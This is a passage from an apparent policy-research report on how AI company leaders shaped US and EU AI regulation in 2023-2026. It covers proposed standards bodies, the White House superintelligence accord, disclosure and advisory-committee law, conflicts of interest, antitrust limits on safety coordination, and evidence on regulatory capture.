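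Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar idea on 14 July. He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would fund Hassabis's body, and independent technical experts would run it under federal oversight. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the experts would test them for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. If the experts found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

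The government's plan also used FINRA as its model. Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the new agency would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials hoped it would satisfy both the banks, which wanted protection from hackers, and the AI companies, which wanted consistent rules. Both industries would help set the standards.

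Bloomberg's report appeared three days after Hassabis's essay, according to an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations. Three days is too short for officials to have read the essay, written a plan and sent it to the chief of staff. But the public dates may mislead, because Hassabis had already discussed his idea with the White House, European officials and rival companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). He told Axios, for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive" and that he hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

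Hassabis could have given Bessent the idea in private, but it is about as plausible that officials gave it to Hassabis or that each side thought of it independently. FINRA is an obvious model for a Treasury Secretary, and Hassabis's 30-day period matches the one in the order Trump had signed six weeks earlier. The shared model alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but dated notes of the private meetings would help.

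FINRA is also an imperfect template for testing AI. It plays little part in approving investment products before firms sell them, whereas the new body's main job would be to examine models before release. The new body would need more technical staff than FINRA, and its decisions could delay a company by weeks in a race with competitors.

Several of those competitors nevertheless liked the proposal. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among its supporters, and Bloomberg reported praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from Musk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration because it called for a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day.

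By mid-August, officials had described the FINRA-style plan to Trump and, separately, to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the week of 17 August, Trump called Zuckerberg. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the proposed regulator. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to abandon it, only to appoint people who shared the President's preference for light regulation. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* reports both accounts.

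In the first version, Zuckerberg was trying to prevent a regulator from being created, while in the second he was trying to influence who would run it. His public position is consistent with both. In an essay that month, he wrote that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China, and a 30-day review could cause such a delay.

Sacks opposed the plan publicly. He compared a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would queue for inspection. On a podcast on 21 August, he proposed copying the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, whose voluntary age ratings had helped Hollywood avoid government censorship. *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese summary by 张 of an American report, adds that Sacks believed Musk supported this proposal. Musk had praised Hassabis's plan a month earlier, so either he changed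 his mind or one of the two accounts overstated his support.

Officials had by then circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Zuckerberg's call and Sacks's campaign are both possible causes. The campaign gave officials who disliked the FINRA model an alternative to support. The White House was already divided, and Trump had only just heard about the plan. Officials were still considering both models in early September. The evidence supports the view that private objections contributed to the delay, but it does not show that Zuckerberg's call alone ended the plan for a regulator.

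### The slowdown and the accord, September

In September Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow the development of their models. Altman and Musk, who also head leading developers, publicly backed him. A slowdown should have cost their companies money, although one that applied to everyone could also have protected the companies already in the lead.

Trump rejected one part of the proposal, and Bessent attacked another before a House committee, telling members not to exempt the companies from liability in return for slowing down. But the waiver Amodei had asked for covered "certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked towards voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. It would have let rivals talk to each other, which is different from protecting them against lawsuits over harm their products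 do. OpenAI had separately backed an Illinois bill to limit such lawsuits, which may explain why Bessent treated the two requests as one.

After talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner on 24 September, Zuckerberg spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, about principles the companies could agree on before meeting Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped gather support. On 29 September the executives had lunch at the White House, and Trump published the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence that evening.

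The evidence for Zuckerberg's role is stronger than Gold's single source for the dinner suggests. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that two more sources confirmed the story. Politico then described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, citing five anonymous people familiar with the meeting. Meta declined to comment to Politico, but nobody in these accounts disputes that he circulated a draft. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the lunch.

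In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said he had urged the meeting "for weeks", so his efforts began well before the dinner and Zuckerberg did not create the occasion. Policymakers were already open to new AI policy after a summer in which AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and Zuckerberg supplied a proposal they could adopt.

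Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including the risk that a model might accidentally break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each test whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members should receive both sets of findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might one day become law.

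Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contained no penalties or deadlines.

Comparing the accord with the plans that leaders had promoted over the summer shows whose preferences it matched.

| Plan | Who would check the models | Effect on a model's release |
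|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency | The government | Could block it |
| Hassabis's standards body | Independent experts, with industry funding and federal oversight | Up to 30 days of access first, voluntary to begin with |
| Sacks's ratings system | An industry association | None, since ratings would be voluntary |
| The accord | Each company and an outside auditor | None stated |

The accord came closest to what Zuckerberg had argued for in August, because it did not require companies to wait before releasing a model. It did not include the shared testing body or the 30 days that Hassabis had wanted, or the agency that Amodei had wanted. Outside auditing was still a real concession, since auditors may find faults that a company would rather not disclose. Its value depends on what auditors are allowed to see and publish, which the accord did not specify.

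The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start. Amodei had just lost the argument over a slowdown, but signing at least secured his rivals' promise of outside audits, and the text's mention of future laws left open the possibility of legislation, his preferred remedy.

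On 3 December, after the administration's AI task force met the six companies, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls were due a month later. These deadlines made the accord more specific than the version Zuckerberg had helped to write, but the commitments remained voluntary.

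### Last words and receptive presidents

In both May and August, staff spent weeks preparing a policy with companies' input, then an outsider took objections directly to Trump. The May draft had gone through the science adviser, the staff secretary and the national cyber director before Sacks reversed himself overnight. Senior officials found such calls frustrating, according to 张. A late objection has an advantage regardless of its merit, because the officials who could answer it may not be on the line. Trump heard several of these arguments separately, whereas Eisenhower had told his rival scientists to meet.

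The evidence is mixed for The Next Web's claim that proposals for binding reviews become voluntary after industry contact. The compulsory draft from the spring did become voluntary after officials had consulted the companies, but the order that Sacks stopped in May was already voluntary. Company leaders also pushed policy in several directions, and the President chose among them. Hassabis proposed a body that might become compulsory later, and Amodei wanted a federal veto from the start.

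Trump mostly chose what he already preferred. Huang had benefited from this in late 2025, when he told a small group in the Oval Office that Trump needed to act against a patchwork of state AI laws. Trump signed an order against those laws shortly afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*. Many other executives were making the same complaint, so Huang probably affected the timing of the order more than its direction. The accord fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying is a way of helping allies, since Zuckerberg gave a president who disliked regulation a finished text and a list of companies willing to sign it.

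That theory explains Mythos less well. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Defense Department, yet its warning moved a reluctant administration towards testing models. The difference may be that officials could check the evidence from Mythos, while the case for the proposed September slowdown rested on forecasts about future models, and a slowdown would have required Trump to give up speed in the race with China. Musk's experience also shows that access alone can have little effect. Reporters credited him with helping to stop the May order, but his support for a slowdown four months later did not persuade the President.

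Close ties to one president can also hurt a company's standing with his opponents. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser, spent much of the year building relationships with officials in Washington. In late October, leading Democrats wrote to Meta about its temporary shutdown of an anti-Trump Instagram account and mentioned its spending on Trump's projects. After Democrats made gains in the November elections, some people at Meta increasingly wondered whether the company had catered too much to Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*.

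## What membership and disclosure records show about conflicts of interest

Reporters had to reconstruct the White House calls of 2026 from anonymous sources, because no law required anyone to disclose them. Other dealings between AI companies and governments leave official records, such as membership lists, financial disclosures and meeting logs. These records can show that someone had an opportunity and a motive to influence policy, but not that policy changed as a result.

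### What the law makes public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 is the main American law on outside advice to the federal government. When a federal agency sets up a group of outside advisers, the group must announce its meetings, hold them in public, publish its papers and include a fair balance of viewpoints. The group can close a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets.

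The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not cover groups that advise Congress or groups made up entirely of federal employees. It also does not apply when an official consults outsiders one at a time, so a cabinet secretary who calls five company heads separately has not created an advisory committee. Subcommittees that report to a larger committee can usually meet in private.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request documents that an agency already holds. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described FOIA as backward-looking and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) as forward-looking, because FACA committees must publish without waiting for a request. Agencies can withhold trade secrets, internal deliberations and personal information. FOIA does not apply to Congress or to the president's closest advisers.

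Companies that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports listing the amount spent, the names of the lobbyists, the subjects, and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. The reports do not identify which officials they met or what they asked for. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying do not have to be listed, so a chief executive can call the president without appearing in any report.

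The European Union discloses more about officials' meetings with lobbyists. Since January 2025, managers at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, may meet lobbyists only if the lobbyists are on a public register. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) also requires the managers to publish minutes within two weeks, including the main points and the positions people took. The Good Lobby, a transparency group, says the rules on publishing meetings now cover about 1,500 officials, up from about 400.

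The decision exempts spontaneous meetings, private or social ones, and expertise that the Commission specifically requested. A conversation like Zuckerberg's with Johnson at the state dinner would therefore probably go unrecorded in Brussels too. A briefing like Casagrande's on biological weapons might also go unrecorded if officials had asked for it.

Some channels do not have to leave a public record anywhere, including telephone calls, private dinners, most unofficial talks abroad, and meetings of industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Members of the US Congress do not have to publish their appointment diaries either. A study based on official records will therefore miss many of the conversations that participants consider most important.

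### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. Four of the other 13 members worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. Another member, Gilman Louie, was a venture capitalist. The rest came mostly from universities, research institutes and government.

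All four companies had an interest in military spending on AI. In December 2022, more than a year after the commission closed, the Pentagon split a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion among them. The award is evidence of their motive, but it doesn't show that the commission had influence, because these companies were the obvious bidders.

In March 2021, the commission's final report warned that China could overtake the United States in AI. It recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, subsidising American chip factories, and giving university researchers access to shared computing power. It also called for a technology council at the White House and an academy to train digital specialists for the civil service.

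Congress acted on some of these ideas before the final report came out. The defense authorization act for 2021 authorised chip subsidies and created a task force to plan the shared computing resource. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52 billion for the chip industry. Congress never created the academy or reached the research target.

The commission said on Twitter that many of its recommendations had affected legislation almost immediately, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for open government. But chip makers had also lobbied for the chip subsidies, senators had introduced a bill for them in June 2020, and a worldwide chip shortage then made the case more urgent. The commission is more likely to have influenced the shared computing resource, which had fewer powerful backers, although Stanford University was also campaigning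 for it.

None of the commission's full or working group meetings in its first year were open to the public, EPIC says. EPIC requested the commission's records and sued in 2019 after getting no answer. The government argued that FOIA did not apply to the commission, but Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that it did. He rejected the government's invitation not to read the law literally, according to EPIC (2019).

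In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission also had to follow FACA because its members were not federal employees (Bloomberg Law, *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open*, 2020). The commission then had to hold public meetings, and it released thousands of pages to EPIC before the two sides settled in July 2021. One of the documents was a report on best practice for advisory commissions, which the commission had received in early 2019. EPIC (2020) noted that the report made no recommendations about transparency or public participation.

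Even then, the government withheld all of Schmidt's 38-page disclosure of possible financial conflicts, which was far longer than those of his colleagues. Part-time federal advisers normally file these forms in confidence, so that ethics officials can check them without making their finances public.

Much of what is known about Eric Schmidt's investments comes from journalists. In October 2022, CNBC searched a commercial database and found that he had invested in several AI start-ups while he was chairman, beginning with Beacon, which helps companies manage freight. Scoop's *Eric Schmidt*, a hostile opinion piece, puts the total at more than 50 AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, says in its profile of Schmidt that a venture capital firm he co-founded backed companies that won federal contracts during those years. His private foundation also made a China-linked investment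 in 2019, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*.

Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, called Schmidt's investments "absolutely a conflict of interest". He also said they were technically legal, according to The Denver Gazette. CNBC, in a report reposted by Newsio (2022), found no sign that Schmidt had broken any ethics rules. The best defence of the arrangement is that Congress set up a panel of industry participants because it wanted their knowledge. That justifies appointing people who already had stakes in AI, but it is a weaker reason to let the chairman buy new stakes while the panel was deciding what the government should fund.

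In 2021 Schmidt co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that continues the commission's work. The commission's executive director joined him, as did Work, and Fortune (2025) reports that Schmidt was still its chair and main funder. FACA and FOIA do not apply to a private body that offers advice on its own initiative, so largely the same leaders can now advise the government without the duties the commission had after EPIC won in court.

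### Who was in the room

Between September and December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI with 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023). Congress is exempt from both FACA and FOIA. Schumer's office still named the guests and published many of their written statements, but it did not publish transcripts.

Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 108 guests at the first six forums. Of these, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The civil society category included trade unions, civil rights groups and conservative think tanks. After seven forums, 13 of 127 guests had come from unions.

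The mix of guests varied greatly from one forum to another. About 60% of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. More than 65 senators attended, but they could not ask questions. Unions had five of the 15 seats at the jobs forum. At the national security forum, Miller found only two civil society groups and one union among 21 guests. Schumer opened that forum by stressing competition with China, then put his first questions to Schmidt, who emphasised the need for more government funding.

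At the forum on catastrophic risk, Schumer asked each of the 17 guests to estimate the probability of disaster. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. This was one participant's impression of people he disagreed with. If he was right, the commercial bias at the forum was towards reassurance. Not all the company representatives were reassuring, since guests from Anthropic and OpenAI worked for firms that warned publicly about extreme risks.

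In May 2024 Schumer and his three co-hosts published a plan based on the forums. It endorsed the $32 billion a year that Schmidt's commission had proposed, but left most questions about regulation to Senate committees. Schmidt had chaired the commission and been a guest at two of the forums. The commission's report was public, however, so the senators could have taken the figure from it without hearing from him again.

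The Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on protecting infrastructure such as power grids. Its official list had 22 members. Thirteen were company heads, ten of them from technology firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Five came from civil society or think tanks, three were public officials, and one was an academic. President Biden had created the board under a law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The board published voluntary guidance that November, and the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees two months later.

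Most of the reported meetings on AI in Brussels were with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them (67%) with industry, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022.

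| Group or meetings | Total | From industry | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | 15 members | 6 (40%), including Schmidt | Count from members' main jobs |
| First six Senate forums, 2023 | 108 guests | 44 (41%) | Miller |
| Homeland Security AI board, 2024 | 22 members | 13 (59%) | Count from the official list |
| European Parliament members' meetings on AI, 2023 | 277 meetings | 185 (67%) | Corporate Europe Observatory |
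| Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI, 2023 | 97 meetings | 84 (87%) | Corporate Europe Observatory |

The rows are not strictly comparable because governments choose board members, whereas lobbyists request many of the meetings, and companies can afford to request more of them. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, though it explained its method and used public data. It counted a parliamentary meeting as being about AI if AI appeared in the log. This would miss meetings with vague descriptions, and Transparency International EU found that "exchange of views" was one of the most common descriptions.

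The 87% figure is also close to normal for the Commission. The Good Lobby (2026) reports that business groups accounted for 84% of meetings in 2025 with the 13 commissioners covered by another Corporate Europe Observatory report, this one on simplifying EU rules. The AI figure therefore reflects business's general advantage in Brussels more than anything specific to AI companies.

### The European code of practice

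The AI Act called for a code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models could meet their legal duties. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 people took part in the consultation. In January 2025 Google complained privately to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

Nearly 400 organisations took part and only about 30 were developers, so Google was right about the headcount. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, found that the developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen of the developers were American companies. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and people involved said they never received the minutes.

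In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

There was a reasonable case for meeting the developers separately, since they knew how their models worked and the code was useful only if they signed it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the process could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some observers criticised the companies' access while others praised how inclusive the process was. Even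 so, a list of participants would have misled readers about who could speak to the drafters.

The Commission also hired three consultancies to help run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the EU's Ombudsman.

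### Philanthropies that pay for policy staff

Some money reaches policymakers through charities. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying for AI specialists to work in Congress and federal departments. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's funds.

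Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Critics told Politico that the fellows could lead Congress to focus on distant catastrophes rather than present harms such as discrimination, and to support licensing rules that would protect the leading companies.

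Horizon replied that it chose and trained its fellows independently of its funders and did not direct their work. Open Philanthropy had also worried about AI catastrophe for years before Anthropic existed, so Moskovitz's investment cannot have been the original reason. A congressional office that accepts a free specialist still gets one from a pool that someone else selected. This arrangement resembles what Hall and Deardorff call a subsidy to legislators, and it could affect which problems an office has time to study.

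In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. The association said it ran the programme independently. Lobbying reports do not cover these fellowships because the fellows work for the legislators.

Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023 for work on subjects including AI and biosecurity. That year RAND staff helped the White House with Biden's executive order on AI, Politico reported. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had served on Schmidt's commission and was one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board. He stepped down as a trustee that December, to pre-empt possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic. RAND said its funders did not determine its findings. Its published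 experiment on biological weapons gives some support to this, since the result was not alarming.

### David Sacks's waivers

A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive this ban if it decides an official's stake is too small to affect his integrity. David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner in a venture capital firm, received two such waivers. The first, dated 5 March 2025 and quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, let him work on general policy for the "digital asset industry", and the second concerned AI.

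*U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. The New York Times later counted 708 remaining technology investments in his disclosures, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings did not give their current value, as a summary by All Global News notes, so outsiders could not check whether the stakes were as small as the waivers implied.

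Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, had received "sham ethics waivers," according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). She said the waivers lacked objective analysis and were meant to let him profit from his position. Sacks said The New York Times had spent months on accusations it could not support, and his lawyers accused the newspaper of ignoring the ethics guidance he had received, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025). Dozens of his friends in the technology industry defended him.

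Sacks's opposition to AI regulation would suit many of his investments, but he may also have held that view before he owned them. The waivers don't show whether he did. They also don't record how he used his access, such as the telephone call that came before Trump cancelled the May 2026 signing.

### When rivals confer on safety

Antitrust law gives AI companies a reason to be careful about what they discuss with one another. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a court might treat a joint slowdown in AI development as such an agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that an existing statute on joint research would only partly protect such a pact.

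On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their main evidence was the public endorsement of Amodei's essay by Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs did not object to any company slowing down on its own.

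The plaintiffs would need to show that the companies had agreed to something, and endorsing a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because American courts generally let competitors lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. Antitrust law therefore does little to stop AI companies from jointly pressing a minister for rules that suit them, though it is a greater obstacle when they try to agree on safety measures among themselves.

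Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said that companies could start without one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* found the same worry among lawmakers and smaller technology firms.

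Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and gave them two positions to respond to, so their answers are not a representative survey of the profession. But officials from both parties had expressed similar views. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs it under Trump, offered to meet any AI company with a specific concern.

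In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, and that statement is one model for guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that similar guidance would help companies exchange warnings about vulnerabilities but would not settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Before making such an agreement, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer, so the public would learn what the rivals proposed to do together, as it would not if an official gave them a private assurance.

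## What interviews and document comparisons show about capture

People who say that AI companies have captured policy may mean any of three things. The moat charge is that company leaders exaggerate danger to get rules that shut out rivals. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had this in mind when he spoke of "moat-digging". The distraction charge is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The obstruction charge is that leaders use their access to officials to prevent rules. Each charge needs different evidence, and evidence for one may count against another.

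### The charges and the replies

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain AI research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Two years later David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he kept up the accusation in 2026. Scott Bessent objected in September 2026 to exempting the companies from liability, which suggests that he shared some of this suspicion.

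Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which does not fit the idea of a corporate plot. Amodei replied to Sacks that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator for other reasons, writes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for new barriers to competition in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. He is equally worried that universities, hospitals, lawyers and media companies might press a regulator to protect them from AI.

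Some of the accusers also have a financial interest. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away when he wrote, so a licensing scheme could have hurt the company, and Sacks had hundreds of technology investments. Their claims could still be true, but these interests are a reason to check them.

The best-known version of the distraction charge came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors in March 2023, responding to the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers and reproduced discrimination. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, likewise wants regulators to focus on the power technology companies already hold.

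Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this charge in a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But ministers have limited time for meetings, while survey respondents can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. The Biden administration did address both discrimination and biological weapons in its 2023 order, though it might have done more about discrimination if nobody had briefed it on pathogens.

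Birhane, Angius and colleagues make the broadest version of the obstruction charge in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), arguing that companies and governments are jointly weakening oversight and that the public "ought to treat [this] as an emergency". They quote a coalition of campaign groups that described Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan as "written by Big Tech interests". Companies can reply that some proposed rules would delay useful products for little benefit, and that a government which already dislikes regulation does not need to be captured to oppose new rules. Several companies have also asked for binding rules.

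The moat and obstruction charges conflict only when critics make them about the same company and the same rule, since a company cannot want a licensing law both passed and blocked. One company might want licensing while another opposes it. A single company might support testing rules it already meets and oppose liability for harm its products cause. The distraction charge is compatible with either, because fear of a future catastrophe could help a company win a licensing law or delay a law on discrimination. All three charges could be partly true even if the danger is real.

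The remedies conflict more than the charges do. Dickinson, who shares the worry about moats, would leave most AI problems to general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which apply to every company and which no AI company helped write. People who make the obstruction charge think a government that passes no new AI rules has done what the companies wanted.

### Seventeen interviews

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, appears to be the first systematic interview study of the subject. Wei held 17 online interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, and promised the interviewees anonymity. One interview was with a group, so there were slightly more than 17 interviewees. They included a current and a former congressional staff member, five people from universities or research organisations, six from American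 think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three from EU civil society, and one from a British think tank.

The researchers found interviewees through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals, and tried to include a range of political views. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed each interviewee a table of ways companies might influence policy, asked whether anything was missing, and asked which mattered most in AI. Two colleagues independently sorted the answers into categories and rarely disagreed.

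| Route of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 15 | Workshops that tell officials which harms matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding laboratories and lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to a famous chief executive |
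| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of a standards body |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

Interviewees described several kinds of agenda setting. A think tank executive said companies' own safety policies and voluntary commitments in effect set the agenda for later regulation. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to chatbots and image generators let companies avoid questions about police and military uses. A former congressional staff member said companies prefer to argue over technical details because they have more of the statistics, and compared arguing with them on those details to debating strategy with an army on its own terms. An expert at a technical research organisation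 thought companies had most influence when they seemed to agree, since governments often defer to an industry consensus. A trade association can create that impression even if a few large members wrote its position.

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, which supports the obstruction charge as a prediction. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One of the two, an economist, said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. That argument holds up well for companies that want to train a frontier model from scratch, but less well for the open-source developers Ng was defending, who can adapt a model that someone else has paid to train. The former congressional staff member made a more modest version of the moat charge, that large companies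 want the law to require what they already do so that competitors have to spend money to catch up.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had. The experts also disagreed about what the public interest required. They proposed 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

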